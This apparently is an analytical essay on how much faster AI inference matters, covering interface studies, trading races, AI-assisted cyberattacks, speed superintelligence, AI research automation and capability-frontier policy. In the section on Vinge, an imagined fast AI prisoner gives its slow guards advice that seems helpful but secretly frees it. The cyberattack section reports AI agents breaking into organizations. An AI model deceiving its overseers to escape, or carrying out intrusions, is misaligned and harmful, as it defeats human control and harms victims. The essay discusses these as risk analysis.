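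Quick responses can also encourage careless work. Shneiderman (1984), reviewing the early experiments, reports that productivity rises as responses get faster, but that errors increase when response times are too short or too long. Users tend to adopt the pace of the system. Liu and Heer describe an experiment with a sliding-tile puzzle in which each move required either a key press or a typed command. People who had to type commands planned further ahead and solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

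### Many judgements inside one interaction

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, already calls a model repeatedly while a programmer types. It predicts the next edit and displays it in the editor for the programmer to accept or ignore. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, November 2026) describes randomized tests of the system. These tests provide some of the best available evidence on how much speed matters to programmers.

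In one test, an older form of speculative decoding made code suggestions take 11% longer to appear for some users. These users saw 8.4% fewer suggestions and accepted 7.9% fewer, so the share they accepted was about the same. They probably saw fewer because a suggestion becomes useless once the programmer has typed past it. But the amount of suggested code that stayed in their files did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so the lost suggestions may have been minor.

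In another test, Microsoft removed a 200-millisecond pause that Copilot adds before it shows a stored suggestion. The pause, which Microsoft kept after the test, is there because text that appears too suddenly can disrupt typing. Without it, suggestions appeared 9% sooner on average, but the number of accepted suggestions did not clearly change. This test was less precise, and its results are compatible with anything from a 17% drop to a 7% rise.

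How Copilot displayed its suggestions mattered at least as much as speed. People accepted 10% fewer suggestions when it showed them only once complete, rather than showing the first part as it arrived.

A tenfold speedup could also make a new kind of tool possible. Suppose a support manager has 200 open complaints and wants to write a rule for choosing which customers to call today. Whenever the manager stops typing, a model judges every complaint against the current wording, and the software re-sorts the list. The service runs all 200 judgements in parallel, and each has a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds and requires 100 tokens.

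At 50 tokens per second, the re-sorted list of complaints appears after 2.2 seconds. By then the manager has often typed more words, so the list reflects an old version of the rule. At 500 tokens per second, it appears after 0.4 seconds. The manager can change "angry" to "angry and still waiting for a refund", see at once which complaints move up, and adjust the wording again. Running more copies of the slower model wouldn't shorten the wait, because each complaint already has its own copy.

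This would be expensive with a leading model. Twenty pauses would require 4,000 judgements and 400,000 output tokens, which would cost $48 at the current Ultrafast price of GPT-6 Astra, not including the cost of reading the complaints. A small model is a better fit if the judgements are easy. Taalas' chip, at 17,000 tokens per second, could generate the 200 judgements for each pause one after another in about 1.2 seconds. The small model would make more mistakes, which may be acceptable when the manager is testing a rule but not if the list determines who gets urgent help.

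### What early users report

Besides the research runs, OpenAI describes using Ultrafast during outages. Engineers have the model read logs, summarize conversations and suggest the next check while the system is still failing. Speed plausibly helps here, since an outage does more damage the longer it lasts and the evidence keeps changing. But OpenAI doesn't report repair times with and without Ultrafast, or the number of research runs and resulting discoveries.

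John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants at Jane Street, a trading firm that tested the service early, says that the speed lets developers work alongside models in "a more focused and productive way". That supports the argument about attention, but it is the impression of a customer quoted in a product announcement. Measurements would help too, because most of Liu and Heer's participants misjudged how a delay affected their own work.

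Thinking Machines quotes a less favourable report from another developer's model card, the document that accompanies a new model. Analytics Drift, a technology news site, identifies the developer as Anthropic. Some people who used the model interactively "perceived [it] as too slow" and got less value from it, but the model did better when it worked alone for long periods.

Thinking Machines takes this as evidence that AI companies have neglected live collaboration, which its own product offers. The report also shows that a slow model can be very useful to someone who doesn't sit and wait for it. It too records users' impressions, and it doesn't show whether the same model running faster would have satisfied them.

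None of the experiments described here gave developers the same strong coding model at two generation speeds and measured the work they completed. Copilot's tests come closest, but they involved short suggestions and delays that differed by only about a tenth, whereas OpenAI advertises a 14-fold speedup.

### Reading, checking and deciding

The main objection to all three arguments is that people soon become the slowest part of the process. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the evaluator METR, examined screen recordings of developers working on 44 programming tasks. When allowed to use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting for its output. By Amdahl's law, even an instant model would have made them only about 4% faster, unless they had changed how they worked.

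Coding agents have since taken on longer jobs, so faster inference can remove more waiting. In the *TraceLab* sessions, though, people still spent most of the time reading, thinking and typing between requests.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how waiting affects chatbot users. In the study, 240 people did three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay made no significant difference to how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the model's text. But they rated the 2-second replies as less thoughtful than the slower ones (an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.1) and as slightly less useful than the 9-second replies. Many took the delay as a sign that the model was thinking.

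The ratings reflect how people interpret a pause more than the value of time. (In the virtual reality study by Maslych and colleagues, delays had the opposite effect and made characters seem less competent.) The finding about behaviour is stronger evidence against the need for speed, but it has two limits. People sent about six prompts each, so the longest delay added less than two minutes to a session of about 25 minutes. Every reply then appeared at only 25 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer took another 20 seconds in all three groups, and nobody experienced a truly fast model.

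A tenfold speedup often only shortens a wait. Suppose a manager asks for a 3,000-word briefing, which takes the model two minutes to write. The manager reads it in 12.5 minutes, at 240 words per minute, and spends another 15 checking the figures. A model ten times as fast writes the briefing in 12 seconds and cuts the total time from 29.5 minutes to 27.7, or by 6%. The manager still does the same work, and saves even less time if they had other work to do during the two minutes.

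Speed matters less for long unattended jobs when nobody needs the result before a set time. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes how OpenAI divided the work in February 2026. The small, fast Spark made quick edits that a developer could interrupt and redirect, while larger models handled tasks lasting hours or days.

The time it takes to check an answer also affects whether a fast model or a slower, better one is the right choice. Suppose the fast model answers in 10 seconds and is right 60% of the time, while the slower one takes 100 seconds and is right 90% of the time. If the user checks each answer and asks again after a mistake, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average time to a correct answer is:

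(response time + checking time) ÷ chance of being right

When checking an answer takes 10 seconds, the fast model needs 33 seconds on average and the slower one 122. When checking takes five minutes, the fast model needs 8.6 minutes and the slower one 7.4. The two take the same time when checking takes 170 seconds. A fast, weaker model therefore suits work that a person can judge at a glance, such as the colour of a button or the next line of code. For a contract or a change to a large program, the slower, better model saves more time because the person has fewer wrong answers to read. A service that runs the better model faster avoids this choice, though the user must still decide whether the time saved is worth the higher price.

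## Speed relative to rivals and to human thought

In a race, a system gains by acting before its rivals do. Suppose a contract goes to whichever of two firms replies first, and both take an hour. If one firm cuts its time to 59 minutes, it wins every contract. If both then cut their time to 10 minutes, the customer hears back sooner, but each firm wins half the contracts, as when both took an hour.

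### Trading races decided in microseconds

Stock exchanges provide the best measurements of such races. A trading firm posts a quote, an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price. When news changes what the shares are worth, other firms race to trade at the old price while the first firm races to cancel its quote. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the firm whose message arrives first can take the whole trade.

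Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of the exchange. Even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and has the same equipment, one still comes first and takes the profit. They studied a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that track the same share index. The two prices typically stayed out of line for 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit from each opportunity hardly changed, so firms had to be much faster to earn it.

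Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) counted the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*. Ordinary market data omit failed messages, so they show only the winner of a race. The researchers obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the notices sent to traders who were too late.

Britain's hundred largest stocks averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. But races made up 22% of trading volume in these stocks, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate the sums at stake in share markets worldwide at around $5 billion a year.

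If N equally fast firms compete for a prize V, each can expect to win V ÷ N on average. With six firms and a £2 prize, that is 33 pence each. A firm with a reliable lead of a few microseconds wins the full £2, which gives every firm good reason to pay for faster equipment. Once they all have it, each can again expect 33 pence, minus the cost of the equipment.

Investors pay for this too, because firms that post quotes charge more to cover their losses in races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost of trading by 17%. Budish and his co-authors propose collecting orders and holding an auction at regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second. A lead of 10 microseconds would then matter only if an auction fell within those 10 microseconds, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Otherwise both orders would reach the same auction, and the better price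 would win.

In a winner-take-all contest, a slightly faster agent wins reliably only when response times are very consistent. Suppose two AI agents each need about ten minutes for a job, with a standard deviation of two minutes. If times are normally distributed, an agent that is ten seconds faster on average wins only 52% of the time, while one that is five minutes faster wins 96% of the time. Most contests between language-model agents are probably closer to this example than to trading on a stock exchange, where a tiny lead can decide who wins.

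Language models are also far too slow for the trading races themselves. At 750 tokens per second, a single token takes 1.3 milliseconds, more than 130 times the usual winning margin. A model could still help by writing or improving the trading software beforehand, as GPT-6 Astra did with its programs for fast games.

### Faster attacks on computer systems

Races in computer security last much longer. An attacker tries to use a weakness before the defender finds and removes it. Speed helps the attacker only if the defender would otherwise have removed the weakness first.

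In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that attackers could now work faster and more persistently, at low cost (Johnson 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). It also said that none of the attacks were novel and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

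The agency was comparing AI agents with human attackers, not fast models with slow ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency credited the agents with working quickly, searching exhaustively, learning at once from failures and being cheap to run at scale. An agent running at ordinary speed has all of these advantages over a person. The attackers were also unlikely to be using premium fast services. They mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described some of the models as old.

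Johnson describes an agent that, given only rudimentary instructions, broke into a healthcare organization in Argentina after 90 minutes. A thousand copies could try a thousand organizations in the same time. A faster model would shorten each attempt but would rarely change the outcome when the weakness had gone unnoticed for years. Automation and low prices therefore explain more of the reported rise than generation speed does.

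Another case shows how little some attackers could gain from a faster model. In an attack called JadePuffer, an AI agent rewrote its code in 31 seconds and carried on, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). A person would probably have needed much longer. Running the same model eight times as fast would have saved at most another 27 seconds. The attack also had basic faults that a faster model would not have fixed. The agent may have invented the address for the ransom payment, and it did not encrypt the victim's data in a recoverable way.

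Defenders can use AI too. The NCSC's chief executive said that it helps them find and fix weaknesses "faster than ever", and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand weaknesses in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). But the agency's chief technology officer for architecture argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). An attacker can let an agent fail repeatedly, while a company has to worry that an agent will break the company's own systems.

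In December the agency put more weight on what the models can do. It titled its next warning *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A more capable model can find attacks that a fast but weaker one would never find, so the November description may soon be out of date.

### The race to patch PHP

A clear recent example of the race between repair and attack involved PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could turn them into a working attack, so the bugs stayed in place. Researchers at the company Calif built a working attack in 2026 with the help of AI, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and dates the discovery to early August.

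A small group then worked on the repair in private for about ten weeks. Details leaked on 20 October, and the PHP project released patches for the flaws the next day. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the patches, and mass activity began shortly after the release.

Generation speed had little to do with how long the repair took. Pearlman says the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. At roughly ten tokens per line, a model running at 54 tokens per second could write 10,000 lines in 31 minutes, and one running at 750 could write them in just over two. The repair took ten weeks, or about 100,000 minutes, and the rest of that time was presumably spent working out what to change, testing it and coordinating the people involved.

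Installing the patches took time too. Website operators spent the release day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A simple model shows how the two sides' speeds interact. If half of the remaining vulnerable servers install the patch every h hours, the share still vulnerable after t hours is:

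share vulnerable = 2^(−t ÷ h)

Suppose attackers need some time after the release to prepare a working attack, since a published patch also gives them clues about the flaw:

| Attack ready after | Half the remaining servers patched every | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 24 hours | 71% |
| 2 hours | 24 hours | 94% |
| 2 hours | 4 hours | 71% |

Attackers reach many more servers if they alone become six times faster, but the share they reach is unchanged if defenders speed up equally. A faster model would help attackers prepare but would do little for an operator who does not know which software a server runs. Equal access to faster models could therefore favour attackers unless defenders automate their updates.

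The attackers started early, but Whittaker writes that operators largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching around the world, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. This is hard to judge afterwards, because most sites would have been unharmed whether the precautions worked or the threat was exaggerated.

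AI mattered here mainly because it helped researchers do something they had not managed in 2024. If the model had taken a few days longer to find the attack, the main events would probably have been much the same.

### A human mind run faster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a much larger lead in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", and gave the example of a complete simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do about a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

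Such a mind would gain much less when it had to wait for the physical world. At 10,000 times human speed, a one-hour chemical reaction would seem to last more than a year. Bostrom therefore expected fast minds to prefer working with digital objects and with other fast minds.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone would add much insight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is only faster than ours, to distinguish it from one that is also better.

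The example of the fast dog is consistent with Bostrom's definition, because the dog still can't do all that a human intellect can, but it shows how much that condition matters. The proof that longer chains of reasoning let a transformer compute more doesn't imply that speed would be enough for the dog, since it assumes that the network has suitable weights. In the Hex experiments, too, a large search alone was not enough for near-perfect play.

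Vinge still thought that weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than it does. Over what felt to it like years, the prisoner could work out advice that seemed helpful to the guards but also set it free. The prisoner is as intelligent as a person, but its speed gives it time to plan that the guards don't have.

### How fast models think compared with people

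In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, expected a leading model in 2030 to think about five times as fast as a person, measured in words per minute. He also thought that an operator could make it another 25 times faster by paying five times as much per token, for a total of 125 times human speed. The 25-fold speedup follows from his earlier rule that each doubling of the price can quadruple the speed. That rule ignores the delays between chips that Erdil describes.

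Steinhardt took human thought to run at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 8.4 tokens per second. By that measure, models have already passed his main estimate for 2030:

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 54 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas' chip | 17,000 | 2,000 |

The small Llama model in the last row most closely resembles Vinge's fast dog. It produces words 2,000 times as fast as a person thinks them, but it can't solve many problems that people can. Words per minute also doesn't measure thought that people don't put into words. In fast video games, agents like GPT-6 Astra often take more than ten times as long as people to choose an action, even if they write quickly.

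A better comparison is the time a person and a model need to do the same task equally well. This works only when both can do the task. The result also depends on the task, so a large speed advantage on easy work is weak evidence of a similar advantage on hard work. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies far faster than any mathematician, but it doesn't speed up mathematics by the same factor.

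The same problem affects comparisons based on hardware. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern processor ticks about 2 billion times, a ratio of 10 million. But a tick is not a thought. At 54 tokens per second, such a processor ticks about 37 million times for each token the model writes, and a neuron firing at its maximum rate could fire nearly four times. Counted in tokens and firings, most of the 10-million-fold advantage disappears. (Neither count measures thought well, since brains and chips both do a great deal of work in parallel.)

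In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the writer Gwern (2025) argues that today's speeds are far below the limit. He starts from a Cerebras demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. He suggests that the same task might take 10 milliseconds if developers combined every available improvement. They could invent a much terser programming language, shorten the model's reasoning, remove parts of the network and build its weights into a specialized chip. They could then run several copies at once and have another model choose the best result.

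Taalas' chip could already write 170 tokens in 10 milliseconds, enough for a short program. But Gwern's figure is a guess about the combined effect of many improvements, several of which would change the model. Shrinking a network may make it less capable, so the 150-fold gain might not apply to a leading model's hardest work.

Gwern also partly answers the dog objection by arguing that speed, strength and intelligence can to some extent substitute for one another in a contest. A robot hand with a fast camera can beat a person at rock-paper-scissors every time because it sees which shape the person is making and responds before the throw ends. It needs no insight into the opponent. A virus is far simpler, yet it can defeat its host by reproducing too quickly for the host to stop it. Speed can therefore win a contest without much intelligence, but scientific research requires a mind that is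 capable of finding the answer at all.

### Three firms with different amounts of time

If AI systems could do research as well as people, their speed might greatly accelerate AI development. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach this by asking what an AI company would lose if its staff had less time. They imagine three firms with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100 chip. The last two rows below follow from the others:

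| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median at a leading AI company | similar to leading AI companies | like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Person-years of work | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |
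| Chip-years per person-year | 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 10 million chips for one calendar year and 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. To them, the year seems to last 50 years and the chips seem 50 times slower.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress on algorithms. If losing that much time and labour makes a firm ten times less productive, gaining as much should make it about ten times more productive. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times more productive, partly because it gains more workers than SlowCorp loses.

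Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why today's speed is special. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are all at the level of our median researcher. An ordinary human company would look to them the way AutomatedCorp looks to us. If they doubted that it could do much better than their own companies, they would presumably be wrong.

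Greenblatt and Lifland give more weight to workers' speed than to their number. They count 50 times as many workers as only about three times as much labour, because large groups duplicate work and are hard to coordinate, but they make no such reduction for working 50 times as fast. Together, the two increases give about 160 times as much effective labour, before accounting for the workers' higher quality.

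Only part of the 50-fold speed comes from faster thinking, though. A factor of three comes from working day and night, and some of the rest comes from better coordination, which leaves less than 17 times human thinking speed. GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast service already writes 89 times as fast as a person thinks in words, so generation speed is not the main obstacle to today's companies matching AutomatedCorp. The scenario needs AI researchers that are as good as the best people and can work on difficult problems at the required speed.

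SlowCorp may also be an unfair baseline. According to a comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, each of its researchers would have 625,000 chips, and a normal training run takes longer than the one week SlowCorp has. SlowCorp would fail partly because its methods suit a different balance of people and chips. If AI research had always worked under those conditions, SlowCorp would do better, and its disadvantage would be weaker evidence of AutomatedCorp's gain. AutomatedCorp, by contrast, would have decades of its own time to adapt.

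### Waiting for experiments

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) identifies two main obstacles to very fast progress. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. A two-month training run would seem to last more than eight years to staff who work 50 times as fast.

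By Amdahl's law, thinking 50 times faster makes research 20 times faster only if everything else takes no more than about 3% of the original time. For research to become 10 times faster, the limit is about 8%. This assumes that the researchers run the same experiments as before. With more time to think, they could choose better experiments, learn more from each result or replace a large test with several small ones. One of the main disagreements is over how much 50 times as much thought would improve an experiment. One commenter on the slow-corporations post expects the benefit of extra thought to diminish quickly.

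Economists often use the following formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought applied this kind of formula to AI research:

progress = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × W^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

C is computing power and W is research work, both relative to an ordinary company. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. The more negative it is, the more a shortage of one input holds back progress. The equal weights of ½ are only for illustration. With the same computing power and AutomatedCorp's 160-fold increase in effective labour, the formula gives:

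| ρ | Speed-up with 160 times the work | Speed-up with unlimited work |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.8 | 32 |
| close to 0 | 12.6 | no limit |

Greenblatt's 20-fold estimate is higher than every figure in the middle column. Better researchers or a larger weight on research work could close some of the gap. But if ρ is −0.4 and the weights are equal, even infinitely fast researchers would speed up progress by a factor of less than six.

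Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that research labor and computing power limit each other so strictly. The computing power available for AI research grew more than 10-million-fold in the 12 years before their post, while researchers did not become much faster or better. If a shortage of one input held back progress that severely, most of the extra computing power should have been useless.

In the comments, a critic replies that total computing power is the wrong measure. Companies need to test ideas on models close in size to the ones they plan to build, and those models grew too, so the number of near-frontier experiments rose much less than the number of calculations. Many methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Researchers might never have developed today's reasoning models through experiments on GPT-2, OpenAI's small model from 2019, because it was too weak for the methods to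 show any benefit.

Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, which would leave it enough computing power to run many experiments near that size. He estimates that using a thousandth of the training computation would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might recover quickly if research had become 20 times faster.

The available data don't settle the dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how easily labour can replace computing power at four leading AI companies. In its basic model, the two replace each other easily. When the estimate accounts for the growing size of the models that researchers need to test, a shortage of either one limits what the other can achieve. The answer therefore depends on how large those test models need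 to be, which is also what Greenblatt and the critic disagree about.

Forethought thinks companies could plausibly work around both obstacles it identifies, and that the first systems that can fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months. One commenter on the slow-corporations post favors a lower estimate, a tenfold speed-up rather than Greenblatt's twentyfold, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 ideas 50 times.

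By January 2026, AI had become an integral part of research at leading companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The report notes that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Widespread use doesn't show how much research would speed up if the AI systems worked faster. Greenblatt and Lifland say that finding out would probably require experiments that vary the labour. A company could now try a small version by running the same research agent at standard and ultrafast speeds, with the same chips for its experiments, and comparing its progress after a month.

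## Whether a faster service advances the capability frontier

Some AI developers have said they don't want to speed up the race for more capable AI, and critics have urged others to hold back too. Such restraint usually concerns the capability frontier, the best that any AI system can do. If selling an existing model at 14 times the speed advances the frontier, a company that favours restraint has to weigh the decision much as it would weigh releasing a new model. Otherwise, it can offer the model at whatever speed its chips allow.

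Anthropic's record shows how much depends on the definition of advancing the frontier. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it did not wish to "advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it at first for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and other companies' public models had narrowed. When Claude 3 came out in March 2024 with test scores above those of OpenAI's GPT-4, some critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise not to push the frontier. The 2023 statement gives a preference about publishing and an account of how the company timed one release, but it contains no outright promise of that kind.

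Anthropic now accepts being in the lead, with reservations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy a leading company's safety practices. He admits this works best for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example draws other companies into the races for both safety and superintelligence. A pseudonymous critic, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and then plans to use its lead for safety research. CA23 calls this strategy deeply flawed but grants that commercial success brings influence over policy. These arguments are about who is ahead, so they can't be applied to a fast service without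 a definition of "ahead".

### Three definitions of the frontier

The simplest definition of the capability frontier is the strongest trained model. On this definition, the frontier advances only when a developer trains a model more capable than every earlier one. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast has the same weights as standard Sol, so it can't have advanced the frontier. Sol itself may not have been the strongest model. According to the newsletter *The Sol Also Rises*, early users praised Sol's persistence but found it less "natively intelligent" than Anthropic's Fable 5.

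A broader definition of the capability frontier is the best paused score, the highest score any system reaches when the time it spends generating tokens doesn't count. Better tools or prompts can raise this score without new training, but in principle faster generation can't, because the model already has as long as it needs. In practice, evaluators have to cap the number of tokens because the longest runs can take days at standard speed. A faster service may therefore lead to higher published scores by making runs with more tokens practical.

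The broadest definition is the best result achievable by a given time:

F(T) = the highest chance of success by time T, at a given cost, among all available systems

A release can advance this frontier at some deadlines but not at others. By Cerebras' measurements, professional work that takes standard Sol an hour takes Ultrafast about 11 minutes. Only Ultrafast can deliver that work within half an hour, but both can deliver it within a day, and neither can deliver it in ten seconds.

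To advance the curve, Ultrafast also has to beat other developers' systems. *The Sol Also Rises* puts the fast mode of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at about 150 tokens per second, a fifth of Sol's maximum. But Xiaomi ran a trillion-parameter model at about 1,000 tokens per second in June, two months before the Ultrafast preview. Any advance by Sol Ultrafast therefore has to come from its combination of strength and speed. For long deadlines, a slower but stronger model such as Fable 5 may still be the better choice.

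The definitions also give different verdicts on other kinds of release:

| Release | Strongest trained model | Best paused score | Best result by a given time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol Ultrafast | No advance | No advance | Advance at intermediate deadlines |
| Better tools for an existing leading model | No advance | Advance | Usually an advance |
| A stronger model that runs very slowly | Advance | Advance | Advance at long deadlines only |
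| A small, very fast model | No advance | No advance | Possible advance on easy tasks with short deadlines |

A developer may be able to give up progress under one definition of the frontier to make progress under another. *The Sol Also Rises* suggests that OpenAI designed Sol to fit Cerebras' chips, and that this helps explain why many people thought Anthropic had pulled ahead in sheer intelligence. The evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI signed a large deal with Cerebras in January and reportedly finished the underlying training run in March. If the guess is right, a company judged only by the strength of its models could seem to be holding back while it focused on speed.

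### The argument that speed is an advance

The case for counting a speed-up as an advance can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The frontier matters because of what people can do, for good or ill, with the best systems available.
2. Some of what people do with AI loses its value if it comes too late.
3. A faster version of a strong model can do some of these things in time when no other available system can.
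4. Releasing it therefore extends what people can do with the best systems available, and so advances the frontier.

People who define the frontier as what AI can do at all, however long it takes, must still have some limit in mind. With no time limit, a very simple program can prove any theorem that has a formal proof. It lists every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a valid proof of the theorem. This would probably take billions of years, and nobody puts the program at the frontier of mathematics.

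Anthropic's 2023 statement was about the rate of progress, which gives a better reason to resist the first premise. Competitors can learn from a new model what is possible and sometimes how to achieve it, but they learn much less from a fast version of a known model because it reveals little about how to train a better one. A fast version could still speed up progress if AI researchers use it to work faster. OpenAI says its research staff use Sol Ultrafast to search for information, query data and summarize what they find.

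The second premise is hard to dispute, and the earlier evidence supports the third. GPT-6 Astra passed far more games when Aggarwal and Welleck slowed the clock, and Cerebras measured a large time saving on professional tasks. These results show that some tasks fit the argument, but not how many.

So the gain is confined to tasks with time limits. It can still count as an advance, because most advances are partial. A model that improved only at chemistry would count as an advance in chemistry. But the size of the advance depends on the task, and it varies a lot among the dangerous tasks that companies worry about most. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need weeks or months of laboratory work, so getting each answer a minute sooner would hardly matter. An attacker who has to act before a victim installs a patch could gain more. Research on AI itself could gain the most, because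 it consists of many rounds of work that build on one another.

A company might also argue that its fast service doesn't advance the frontier because others would soon sell the same speed. This argument has some force, since several companies introduced fast services during 2026, but it applies equally to new models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of a few months is too short to matter, hardly any release by a leading company advances the frontier. Anyone who thinks a short lead does matter should apply the same standard to speed, and estimate how much sooner rivals will respond because of the release. A shortage of suitable chips could slow rivals down, but it also limits how many customers can use the fast service in the meantime.

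The objection that users could simply have waited is reasonable for a single report due next week, but not when the situation changes in the meantime, as it does for a moving key on a screen. The objection also gets weaker as waits add up. A project with 200 successive eight-hour runs takes 67 days, even if people need no time between runs. At 5.6 times the speed, it takes 12 days. Users could have waited the other 55 days, just as someone with last year's model could have waited for this year's, but being at the frontier has always meant getting a result before others can.

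A faster service therefore advances the frontier if the frontier is the best result achievable by a given time. Whether a cautious company should hold back such a service depends on how large the advance is and which tasks it affects. For example, few people would want to delay a fast tier that mostly helps customer support agents look up orders.

### How company policies and laws treat speed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its plan for preparing for severe harm from its models, tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could create unprecedented ones.

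Speed is not a tracked category in OpenAI's framework. But besides new models, the framework covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if those changes mean that earlier safety reports no longer apply. A 14-fold speed-up could qualify, though the framework's examples are changes such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

Speed also affects which self-improvement level a model reaches. According to the summary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High level depends on the model having an impact on OpenAI's researchers comparable to giving each of them a capable assistant. An assistant who answers in seconds has more impact than an equally clever one who takes ten minutes. One sign of the Critical level is progress equal to a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A faster service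 could help a model meet that criterion with no change to its weights.

OpenAI has said little about speed when applying the framework. In February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). A week later OpenAI released the much faster GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and said that it had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in cybersecurity or biology. That claim is believable because Spark is smaller and weaker, but in making it OpenAI referred only to capability tests and didn't discuss whether running at over 1,000 tokens per second affects the risk.

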